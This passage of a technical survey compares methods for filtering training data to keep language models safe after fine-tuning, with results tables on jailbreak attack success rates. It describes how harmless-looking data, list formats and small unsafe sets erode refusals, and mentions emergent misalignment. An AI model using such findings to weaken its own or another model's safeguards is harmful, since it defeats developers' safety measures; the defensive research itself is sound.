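1. Zhang and colleagues take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They average the activations over each response and subtract the mean for refusals from the mean for harmful answers. The result is the compliance direction $v$.

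2. They choose the layer where this direction best separates the two kinds of response. Their layer score is the share of the variation along $v$ that lies between the classes. For two equally large classes whose means lie a distance $D$ apart along $v$, each with standard deviation $s$, it simplifies to

$$\frac{D^2}{D^2+4s^2}.$$

The score is 0.5 when $D/s=2$ and 0.8 when $D/s=4$. The search picks layer 14 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 19 in Qwen2.5. In each model, this is one layer after LARF's choice. Unlike LARF's search, this search doesn't require the model to generate any text.

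3. They average the activations over each training response and project the result onto $v$. In principle, they would then subtract the projection of the model's own answer. To avoid generating that answer, they subtract the projection of the last token of the request instead.

4. They rank the examples by the difference and remove those with the highest scores.

The shortcut in step 3 gives up part of the advantage of a shift. At the last token of the request the model has written nothing yet, so that vector can't reflect how long its answer would be or whether it would use a list. If $q(x)$ is the projection of that token, the score becomes

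$$a(x)-q(x)+c(y')+f(y').$$

The request's contribution cancels only to the extent that $q(x)$ resembles $a(x)$, and the contribution of length and format doesn't cancel at all.

DataShield's scores fit this prediction. The 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples have much longer responses than the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The high-scoring examples also include more brainstorming and open-ended questions, while the low-scoring ones are mostly classification and questions about a supplied passage. One low-scoring example is a question about whether cats have wings, answered in two short sentences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that open-ended questions increase compliance more, but these questions also have longer answers, so DataShield needs the same length control as LARF.

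Some of the examples it selects do have suspicious content. One high-scoring Dolly prompt is a request for ways to trick a parent into believing the writer is too sick for school, and the response explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb. The whole example is only a few sentences long, so length alone probably doesn't explain its score.

Zhang and colleagues defend the shortcut by correlating the average scores of accepting and refusing responses from seven datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the responses were. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in all three models. This shows that the score distinguishes acceptances from refusals, which is fairly easy, especially since the responses for Alpaca and Dolly were stock phrases. In a normal dataset, nearly every response is an acceptance, so the filter has to tell more damaging acceptances from less damaging ones.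 The correlation also doesn't compare the shortcut with shifts calculated from the model's own answers.

### How well DataShield ranks the data

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with rankings from LARF, DataShield and the guard model Llama Guard 3. For Llama Guard 3, they ranked the examples by the model's estimated probability that each was unsafe. The table gives the HarmBench attack success rate after training on each method's 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked examples.

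| Model and data | LARF: highest / lowest | DataShield: highest / lowest | Llama Guard: highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 32% / 1% | 51.5% / 1% | 25% / 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 86% / 3.5% | 86.5% / 0% | 84.5% / 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 30% / 0% | 32% / 0% | 19.5% / 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 77% / 2.5% | 85% / 1.5% | 38% / 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 24.5% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 0.5% | 22% / 11% |
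| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 78.5% / 9.5% | 88% / 8.5% | 83.5% / 36% |

DataShield found more damaging examples than LARF in 16 of 18 comparisons across the three benchmarks, and its average lead over all 18 was eight points. Measuring a shift may not be the reason, because DataShield also uses a different layer, averages over the response, and uses a projection instead of cosine similarities. Running DataShield with and without the subtraction in step 3 would isolate the effect, but Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

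On Dolly, the guard model's highest-ranked examples did about as much damage to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 as LARF's did, despite the guard model's inability to recognise safety-degrading examples. Dolly evidently contains some questionable requests, such as the one about the fake fever, and the guard model can rank these highly even if it would label most of them safe.

Training on the Dolly examples that the guard model ranked safest gave attack success rates of 36% to 54.5%, compared with at most 9.5% for the examples that LARF and DataShield ranked safest. Representation-based methods are therefore much more reliable than the guard model at identifying which harmless-looking examples are safe to train on.

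In Zhang and colleagues' own timings, DataShield took 30 minutes to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama 3, while LARF took 10. These timings may cover only the ranking and leave out LARF's layer search, which Zhang and colleagues criticise as computationally demanding.

### Removing data with DataShield

Zhang and colleagues also removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest, this time with Alpaca and Dolly. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

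| Model and data | Before training | No filtering | After LARF | After DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 50.25% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |

The table leaves out the other two Dolly results because they seem to contain copying errors. Qwen2.5's three rates without filtering exactly match Llama 3's after filtering with Bi-Anchoring, and the two models also have the same rates after filtering with GradSafe.

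LARF had a much larger effect here than in Li and colleagues' removal test. For Llama 3.1 trained on Alpaca, it lowered the attack success rate by 22 points. One likely reason is that Alpaca and Dolly mix many kinds of task, so a filter has more to choose between than it does with PubMedQA. Another likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' training method left more damage to prevent. They adjusted all four attention matrices in each layer as well as the feed-forward network, while Li and colleagues adjusted only two of the attention matrices in their removal test.

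The damage may also rise faster than the simple proportional model assumes. Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3 8B as it trained on Dolly. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved most of the way in a harmful direction, and then dropped below 1. A modest change in the data could make a large difference if a model is near the point where its refusals collapse.

Zhang and colleagues compared filtered data with the full 10,000 examples rather than with 8,000 random ones, so some of the improvement, though probably a small part, comes from training on less data. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 26.25% with 1,000 random Alpaca examples and 61.75% with 10,000. If the rate rises with the logarithm of the number of examples, randomly removing 2,000 of the 10,000 would lower it by only about 3 points.

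On these figures, LARF prevented 44% of the damage that training on Alpaca did to Llama 3.1, and DataShield prevented 58%. Even with DataShield's filtering, the model answered nearly three times as many harmful requests after training as before.

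## Examples that are only partly harmful

The filters described so far keep or remove each training example as a whole, which suits text that is harmful throughout. But an upload could contain a long, useful guide to maintaining an old car, with one sentence on disabling a neighbour's brakes. Removing the whole guide would discard mostly useful text, and a filter may fail to detect the harmful sentence.

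### How averaging dilutes harm

Suppose the guide has 200 tokens, of which 10 carry a harm signal of 1 and the other 190 carry none. The average signal is 10/200 = 0.05. Ordinary differences between texts, such as topic or tone, can easily be larger. If the averages of safe texts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the guide is only half a standard deviation above a typical safe text. Under the Gaussian model used earlier, this gives an AUROC of 0.64, and a filter set to remove 1% of safe texts would catch about 3% of guides like this one. A text that is harmful throughout would be 10 standard deviations above the safe average, and the same filter would practically never miss it.

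The problem gets worse with length. In a text of 2,000 tokens, the same ten-token sentence raises the average by only 0.005.

### Last tokens, maxima and segments

A filter that uses the last token's vector may dilute harm less than one that uses an average, because attention gives some tokens more weight than others. If the model gave each of the ten harmful tokens ten times the weight of any other token, they would supply 100/290, or 34%, of the total instead of 5%. But models learn to attend to whatever helps them predict the next token, and the brakes sentence may not help much at the end of a car maintenance guide. The last token's vector could therefore be better or worse than an average.

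A filter could instead score every token and use the highest score, or divide the text into segments and use the highest segment average. A simple model shows the trade-off. Let the score of token $t$ be

$$x_t = h_t + u + e_t,$$

where $h_t$ is 1 for a harmful token and 0 otherwise, $u$ is an offset shared by the whole text, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $e_t$ is independent variation from token to token. The table gives the recall for the 200-token guide if each filter may remove 1% of safe texts of the same length. The segments are 20 tokens long, and one of them contains the whole harmful sentence.

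| Score for the text | Recall when $e_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 | Recall when it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 3% | 3% |
| Highest token | 88% | 12% |
| Highest segment average | 89% | 47% |

The average does badly in both cases because it dilutes the harm signal. The maximum avoids dilution, but a safe text of 200 tokens has 200 chances to produce a false alarm, so the threshold has to be high. With the noisier tokens, the threshold is about 2.4, far above the harm signal of 1. Averaging within segments cancels much of this noise and dilutes the harmful sentence only by half.

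A segment boundary may cut the harmful sentence in two. If five tokens fall on each side, recall in the less noisy case drops from 89% to 28%. Overlapping segments that start every ten tokens would always contain a ten-token sentence whole, but they would add a few more chances for a false alarm. The developer should also run the entire text through the model before dividing up the vectors, because the meaning of a sentence can depend on its context. A sentence about mixing two cleaning products may be a warning or an instruction, and the model often needs the preceding sentences to distinguish the two.

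### Removing ordinary text from the comparison

Dilution also affects the reference sets, since harmful references contain many ordinary words. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, with a method they first called DABUF. Data attribution is the search for the training examples responsible for a model's behaviour. Their filter ranks training examples by how similar their hidden states or gradients are to those of a few known unsafe examples.

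The current version was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*. It distinguishes the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from neutral ones, such as stop words (very common words like "the") and harmless facts. Neutral tokens make the text fluent but add noise to its representation. The method reduces this noise in both the unsafe references and the training examples before comparing them.

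An invented example shows why denoising only one side may not be enough. Suppose a representation has coordinates for harm, car maintenance and cookery. The unsafe reference is the car guide, whose tokens are 10% harmful and 90% about maintenance, so its representation is $(0.1, 0.9, 0)$. The training examples are a harmless maintenance text, $(0, 1, 0)$, and a recipe that is 10% harmful, $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$. The filter should rank the recipe higher.

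| Treatment | Cosine similarity of the harmless maintenance text | Cosine similarity of the partly harmful recipe |
|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 95% of the neutral part removed from the reference only | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 95% removed from the reference and the training examples | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Without denoising, the filter finds texts about cars. Denoising the reference helps, but the recipe still ranks below the harmless text because its vector is mostly about cooking. The recipe ranks first only when the filter also removes most of the neutral part from the training examples. This result depends on the filter being able to tell neutral tokens from critical ones, which is the hard part of the task. If it discarded the word "brakes" as an ordinary car part, it could lose some of the evidence of harm.

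The method's developers report that denoising significantly improved attribution on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and on gender bias, and that the method outperformed rivals based mostly on moderation classifiers. Noise from neutral tokens matters most when unsafe examples are rare, because there are then many more safe examples that it could push to the top of the ranking. Pan and colleagues point out that even small amounts of unsafe data can lead to harmful behaviour.

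Research on influence, which estimates how training on an example affects a model, has run into a similar problem. Coalson, Bae and colleagues found in *IF-GUIDE* that standard influence functions were ineffective at discovering harmful training records. They developed a version that attributes toxic behaviour to individual tokens, then suppressed those tokens in training instead of discarding the whole record.

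*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, also retrained models after filtering. In one setting, removing the 30 examples that a gradient-based method ranked as most unsafe improved safety more than removing the 30 chosen by WildGuard, a guard model. The results average five rounds of answers from the retrained models, which reduces chance variation from generating the answers but not from training.

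### Filtering whole documents before pretraining

Pretraining data contains many mixed documents, such as a long news report with one paragraph of technical detail, but developers usually keep or remove each document as a whole. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered pretraining data this way to try to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A large language model extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, passed without further review. The rest could go to a text classifier, fine-tuned from the small language model ModernBERT, which decided whether to remove each one.

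This filter's word list uses only the text, and its classifier is a separate model with its own representations, so the filter does not use the representations of the model being trained.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data. For one model, they filtered with the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the documents for the annealing stage, a shorter final stage with more high-quality and specialised text. For a second model, they added the classifier in the annealing stage, which cut the removals there to 5.0%. The classifier therefore cleared almost half of the annealing documents that the word list had flagged. If its classifications were mostly right, the word list alone discards nearly as many acceptable documents as unwanted ones.

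The filtered models still resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities. However, they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

### Labelling individual tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove only the unwanted tokens from a document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models were too small to show any. They aimed to make the models bad at medicine while keeping them good at everything else, including the neighbouring subject of biology.

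A classifier for tokens needs labeled tokens to learn from, and nobody has a large supply of these. Rathi and Radford created them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. They took a published autoencoder for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and labeled the tokens in four steps:

1. One language model described in words what each feature responds to, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical features.

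2. They labeled a token medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their average activation. One feature was not enough, because some of them also respond to biochemistry.

3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all.

4. They repeated the third step until no more labels changed.

The last two steps extend the labels from keywords to passages. In "insert the catheter", the second step might label only "catheter". The label can then spread to "the" and from there to "insert" if a medical feature is at least slightly active on each.

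### A cheap classifier on small models

Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labeled only a sample this way and trained a linear probe on 8.2 million of its tokens, half of them medical. The probe works like the logistic probes described earlier, but it classifies each token's vector instead of one vector per example.

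The vectors come from two small language models trained for the purpose. One reads the text left to right and the other right to left, and the probe receives both vectors for each token, concatenated. With the left-to-right model alone, the vector for "virus" at the start of a sentence would contain no information from the later words that show whether the sentence is about influenza or computers.

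Rathi and Radford measured each probe with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,PR}{P+R}$$

A probe on ModernBERT-large (395 million parameters) scored 0.812 on held-out web text. The first version of the two-model design, with 61 million parameters per model, scored 0.880. Adding medical papers to the models' pretraining data made little difference, but enlarging the models to 224 million parameters raised the score to 0.894. Small models trained on suitable data therefore gave better representations for this task than a larger general-purpose model.

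These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes. The final probe disagrees with about 11% of the labels, and it may be right in some of those cases.

Token labels may not be necessary. Rathi and Radford also had a language model label whole sentences or documents, and gave every token the label of the text around it. Probes trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, though the resulting filters fell further behind in larger models. The method probably works because neutral words occur in both medical and non-medical documents. If "the" has a medical label half the time, the probe learns nothing from it, but it can learn from "catheter", which nearly always has a medical label. This result is encouraging for fine-tuning, where reference sets usually have one label per example.

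### Masking and removing tokens

Rathi and Radford tested two ways of keeping a model from learning the flagged tokens. With masking, the model still reads these tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. If $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, the training loss is

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is all the text before token $t$. Removal uses the same loss but also replaces every flagged token in $x_{<t}$ with a placeholder.

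In the sentence "the nurse inserted the catheter and closed the door", a model trained with masking would still see "catheter" when it learned to predict "door". Masking keeps the context coherent, but the model could learn something about catheters from the words that follow "catheter". Removing the word prevents this but leaves a gap in the text.

### Token filtering compared with document filtering

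Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches by varying the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then training a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the data. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. The document classifier was the worse filter even though it had the higher F1 score on its own task (0.941 against 0.894), because even a perfect decision about a mixed document either removes the good text or keeps the bad.

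The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The figure of 7,000 is less certain because it seems to depend on extending the trend of the unfiltered models below the smallest one. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is a roughly 900-fold range of compute if compute grows with the square of model size.

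Prediction loss also favours token filters, since it measures exactly what they prevent the model from learning. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on medical exam questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two standard medical exams. Their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably, except for a slight decline in biology under token filtering. Token filtering also reduced correct answers to open-ended health questions, by a factor of 10 according to one part of the paper and up to 20 according to another. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

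Token removal was also the hardest to undo. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, a method that makes a trained model forget a subject by scrambling its representations of it. The ratio was 3 after masking and 13 after removal, so most of the advantage over document filtering came from hiding the flagged tokens completely.

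The filtered models could still recognise medical text. Linear probes on their activations separated medical from other tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model did, but not noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learn to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This fits the finding that the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar to them.

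When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate by removing more medical tokens, but it also removes more non-medical tokens. They found that larger models could still learn other subjects from the remaining text, though every model lost some general ability. A developer with a small fine-tuning dataset can spare much less text than they could.

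### From medical tokens to harmful answers

Medical content is easier to identify token by token than harmful content. Words such as "catheter" are medical almost wherever they occur, but the words in a harmful answer are often ordinary and dangerous only because of the request. "Wait until the family has left" could come from break-in instructions or from plans for a surprise party. A classifier that reads the whole conversation could in principle distinguish these cases, but its training data would have to include examples of both.

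A token filter could keep most of the car guide by masking the sentence about brakes. It would be less effective on an answer to a harmful request, because such an answer also teaches the model to be willing to answer. If the filter removed every dangerous detail from the break-in instructions but kept the harmless words "Sure! Here are the steps" at the beginning, training on those words after a harmful request would still teach the model to comply. The developer would do better to remove the entire response whenever the request is harmful, and to use token filtering for isolated passages in otherwise useful text.

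Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some tokens could improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. Their filter would leave these tokens in the training data because its classifier is designed to detect tokens that contain such knowledge.

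## Resemblance to harmful data and influence on training

The fifth premise is that the examples most similar to harmful ones are largely those that would do the most damage in training. Resemblance is measured by comparing activations, for instance by their cosine similarity. Influence is how much a training step on one example changes the model's loss on another. The loss is high when the model assigns a text low probability, so if training on a list of party games lowers the loss on break-in instructions, the model has become more likely to write those instructions.

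### Estimating influence from gradients

A researcher could measure influence directly by training a model with and without each example, but 10,000 examples would take 10,000 extra training runs. Most methods estimate it instead. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on example $z$. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ gives the rate at which that loss changes with each weight. One step of gradient descent on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights to

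$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta).$$

If the step is small, the loss on a harmful reference $z'$ changes almost linearly with the weights:

$$\ell(z';\theta')\approx\ell(z';\theta)+\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the estimate:

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta).$$

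The loss on the harmful reference therefore falls by the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. In a model with two weights, gradients of (2, 1) and (3, −1) have an inner product of 5, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the loss falls by about 0.05. A negative inner product means the step makes the harmful answer less likely.

The estimate covers one small step from the current weights. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

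Gradients also take more computation than representations. *DATE-LM* estimates that running a token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, or about six if gradients are computed too. In its experiments on selecting fine-tuning data, scoring the candidates took about four hours with representations and nine with gradients. Storage is a bigger problem. At two bytes per number, the full gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB per example, compared with 8 KB for a representation of 4,096 numbers. Researchers therefore compress gradients by random projection, which roughly preserves their inner products.

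### What resemblance leaves out

For a single token and a single weight matrix, the gradient is the product of the matrix's input activation $x$ and an error signal $\delta$, which records how the loss changes with the matrix's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

$$\langle \delta x^\top,\;\delta' x'^\top\rangle=(x\cdot x')(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

The first factor measures resemblance, and the second compares what the model would learn from the two examples. Influence across a whole example is a sum of many such products, but one product is enough to show how resemblance and influence can differ.

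The last matrix in the model turns an activation into a score for each possible next token. Suppose a response can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The error signal for each word is the model's probability for it, minus 1 if the word is correct. If the harmful reference is the break-in question answered with "Sure", and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 10%, the error signal is (−0.9, 0.9), with the value for "Sure" first.

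| Training example | Probability of "Sure" before training | Error signal | $\delta\cdot\delta'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another burglary question, answered "Sure" | 10% | (−0.9, 0.9) | 1.62 |
| The break-in question, refused with "Sorry" | 10% | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.18 |
| Party games, answered "Sure" | 98% | (−0.02, 0.02) | 0.036 |

The refused question has the same activation as the reference at this point, yet training on it makes the harmful answer less likely. The party games have very little influence because the model would have output "Sure" anyway. Influence therefore depends partly on how an example compares with the model's own behaviour. DataShield's shift score is meant to approximate this comparison, while LARF doesn't include it.

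### Matching by representation and by gradient

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used both resemblance and influence to look for harmless examples that weaken refusals. Their representation method selects the examples whose last-token vectors are most similar to those of harmful references. Their gradient method computes each example's gradient from the loss on the first ten response tokens. The example's score is that gradient's similarity to the average gradient of ten harmful requests with compliant responses, minus its similarity to the average gradient of the same requests with safe responses. He and colleagues normalise the gradients first, because raw gradients gave short examples higher scores. Li and colleagues later tested the gradient method against LARF under the name Bi-Anchoring.

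They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it with 520 harmful requests. The original model answered none of them. The table gives attack success rates after training, averaged over five runs. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Most harmful by representation | 71% | 31.8% | 18.3% |
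| Least harmful by representation | – | – | 47.3% |
| Most harmful by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Least harmful by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% | 19.4% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the harmless Alpaca examples did as much damage. On the mathematics problems, the representation method ranked the less damaging examples higher. He et al. conclude that gradients are more reliable than representations across datasets.

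The comparison is not quite fair because only the gradient method had safe references. When He and colleagues removed them, the gradient method also ranked examples backwards. Training on the Dolly examples it ranked most harmful then gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, compared with 47.9% for those it ranked least harmful. The missing references could therefore explain the representation method's backwards ranking on GSM8K. LARF, which uses both safe and harmful references, beat the gradient method on Alpaca and Dolly, but its value for mathematics data remains doubtful because removing the examples it selected from MetaMath barely improved safety.

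The sign of the gradient estimate also seems unreliable. Training on random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13%, even though their gradients had an average cosine similarity of about −0.04 with harmful gradients. A negative similarity implies that training should at first make harmful answers less likely. The estimate was still useful for ranking examples, because lists had a higher similarity (+0.05) and did more damage.

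He and colleagues also tested the effect of lists directly by rewriting the responses in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate rose from 13% to 55.5%. This is better evidence that format matters than the lists among LARF's top-ranked examples, because the requests and most of the wording stayed the same. The reason may be that a chat model would normally begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", so an answer that begins with "1." produces an error signal that the model can learn from.

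### Filtering a large dataset by gradient

Reddy and colleagues made gradients cheap enough to score the whole of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight GPUs. They compute them with Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, and only in its last four layers, which avoids most of the extra computation. They project the gradient of each weight matrix down to 32 × 32 numbers and approximate the result by a product $uv^\top$ of two vectors of 32 numbers. The similarity of two examples is then

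$$s(z,z')=\sum_m (u_m\cdot u'_m)(v_m\cdot v'_m),$$

where $m$ runs over the matrices. As in the single-token formula, each term combines a comparison of error signals with a comparison of activations.

They compared each example with clusters of 43,469 unsafe responses and removed the 20% that were most similar. They also tried removing 20% at random, the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe, and the 20% that He and colleagues' gradient method ranked highest. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three training runs, under GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to each harmful request.

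| Model | Nothing removed | Random | Judge | He and colleagues' method | Reddy and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 40% | 39% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48% | 46.3% | 49% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7% |

The new method also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several conversation turns. It lowered the attack's success rate by 3 to 7 points compared with no filtering. The gains extend to models from other developers, so a small model can apparently estimate the influence of training data on larger and unrelated ones.

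Filtering did little harm to capability. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, medicine and instruction-following changed by between −1.0 and +2.3 points. All four models refused harmless requests about as often as when trained on unfiltered data, but three refused them 3 to 6 points more often than when trained on data with random examples removed. A small part of the safety gain may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind.

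Removing more data does not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but it was back to 39% when 40% was removed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that larger removals start to include data that support safety. This may already happen to some extent at 20%, where the filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the parts of Tulu 3 meant to teach safe behaviour. One removed example is a plain refusal of an illegal request. The target set contains only unsafe responses, so the score cannot subtract an example's similarity to refusals.

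These results show that filtering by influence can outperform a judge that reads the text. They don't show that it outperforms filtering by resemblance, because Reddy and colleagues did not test a representation-based filter. The method from He and colleagues also uses gradients but performed much worse here, so how a method computes and compares gradients matters a great deal.

Influence estimates made before training can fail to identify harmful data, as a separate experiment on emergent misalignment showed. In emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 matched secure ones by their gradient similarity to such answers. With models already trained on the insecure code, the AUROC for separating the two sets was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. With the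 original models, it was 0.552 and 0.431, close to chance. A filter has to use the original model because it must choose the data before training starts.

### Finding unsafe examples and making the model safer

*DATE-LM* tests both resemblance and influence on the same data and then retrains the models. It mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples from one of three collections into 10,000 ordinary conversations. Its resemblance method, Rep-Sim, scores an example by the average cosine similarity between its last-token vector and those of 10 to 30 unsafe references. LESS, its leading influence method, compares gradients after adjusting them for how the optimiser updates the weights.

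With Llama 3.1 8B, Rep-Sim was much better than LESS at finding the unsafe examples. It scored 0.989 on the benchmark's metric, the area under the precision–recall curve (roughly the average precision as recall increases), while LESS scored 0.627 and a random ranking would score below 0.01. However, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest led to a lower attack success rate than removing Rep-Sim's top 30.

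| Unsafe examples from | Nothing removed | Rep-Sim's top 30 removed | LESS's top 30 removed | No unsafe examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 40.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 32% |
| XSTest | 86% | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| JailbreakBench | 60% | 74% | 55.3% | 56% |

Individual figures are very noisy. For example, removing Rep-Sim's top 30 JailbreakBench examples seems to have made the model worse, even though almost all of them were unsafe. Removing LESS's top 30 ToxicChat examples left the model safer than one trained without unsafe examples. The rates are consistent with test sets of only 10 to 30 prompts, each answered five times. But across three models and three collections, LESS gave the lower rate in all nine comparisons, by 6 points on average, which is unlikely to be chance.

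The unsafe examples that most resemble the references therefore probably don't always do the most damage. LESS may also have removed some ordinary conversations that weakened refusals. Those removals would count as errors in the detection score but help the retrained model. Either way, detection accuracy is a poor substitute for retraining when a developer chooses between filters.

Both methods did much worse when the benchmark added 66 to 121 refusals of unsafe requests to the data. Rep-Sim's score fell from 0.989 to 0.585 and LESS's from 0.627 to 0.372, while the guard model WildGuard's score barely changed. Neither Rep-Sim nor LESS had refusals among its references. In the single-token example, a refusal had negative influence on a harmful answer. Over a whole response, later words on the same subject could outweigh the opening "Sorry". Pan and colleagues designed their denoising to reduce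 this kind of shared content.

### Similarity to the data that made the model safe

LARF treats closeness to refusals as a sign that data is safe. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) found that models lost more of their safety when the fine-tuning data resembled their safety-training data, which seems to contradict this. They taught Llama 2 base models to follow instructions and added 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, each a harmful request paired with the official Llama 2 chat model's response. For each of four fine-tuning datasets, they built one model with the safety examples most similar to that dataset and another with the least similar, then fine-tuned both on the dataset.

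The model with the most similar safety data gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points over all 16. But the 13-billion-parameter models with similar safety data were already 5 to 6 points more harmful before fine-tuning, perhaps because examples chosen for their similarity to one dataset cover fewer kinds of request. The 7-billion-parameter models started almost equal, and their average gap after fine-tuning was only 2.6 points. The amount of safety data mattered more. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 45–48% of test requests with 1,000 selected safety examples and to 32% with all 7,774.

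The influence formula shows how both findings could be true. Training on an example lowers the loss on a refusal by an amount proportional to $(x\cdot x')(\delta\cdot\delta')$, where $x'$ and $\delta'$ now belong to the refusal. The second factor tends to be positive when the training example is also a refusal, so greater resemblance strengthens the model's safety, and negative when the example is a compliant answer, so greater resemblance does more damage. Hsiung and colleagues' fine-tuning data consist mostly of compliant answers, so their similarity to the safety data reflects shared topics and formats. Closeness to a safe reference is reassuring only when it comes from similar responses. LARF's score is largely unaffected by shared topics and formats because its two reference sets contain the same requests.

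Hsiung and colleagues also found that the training examples' similarity to one another may affect how often the model gives harmful answers. They grouped the examples in the Alpaca dataset into 20 clusters by their representations and trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples from a cluster made up of lists. The model then gave harmful answers to 56.3% of test requests, compared with 40.7% after training on the 100 examples most similar to harmful references. They attribute the difference to the cluster's uniformity, but they tested only clusters dominated by lists, so the list format could be responsible.

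The uniformity of a set of examples could affect its influence on training, because similar gradients add up while dissimilar ones partly cancel. The average of 100 gradients of equal length is a tenth as long as each one if they are all perpendicular, and 0.71 times as long if their average cosine similarity is 0.5. A filter that scores examples one at a time can't account for this.

### Subliminal learning

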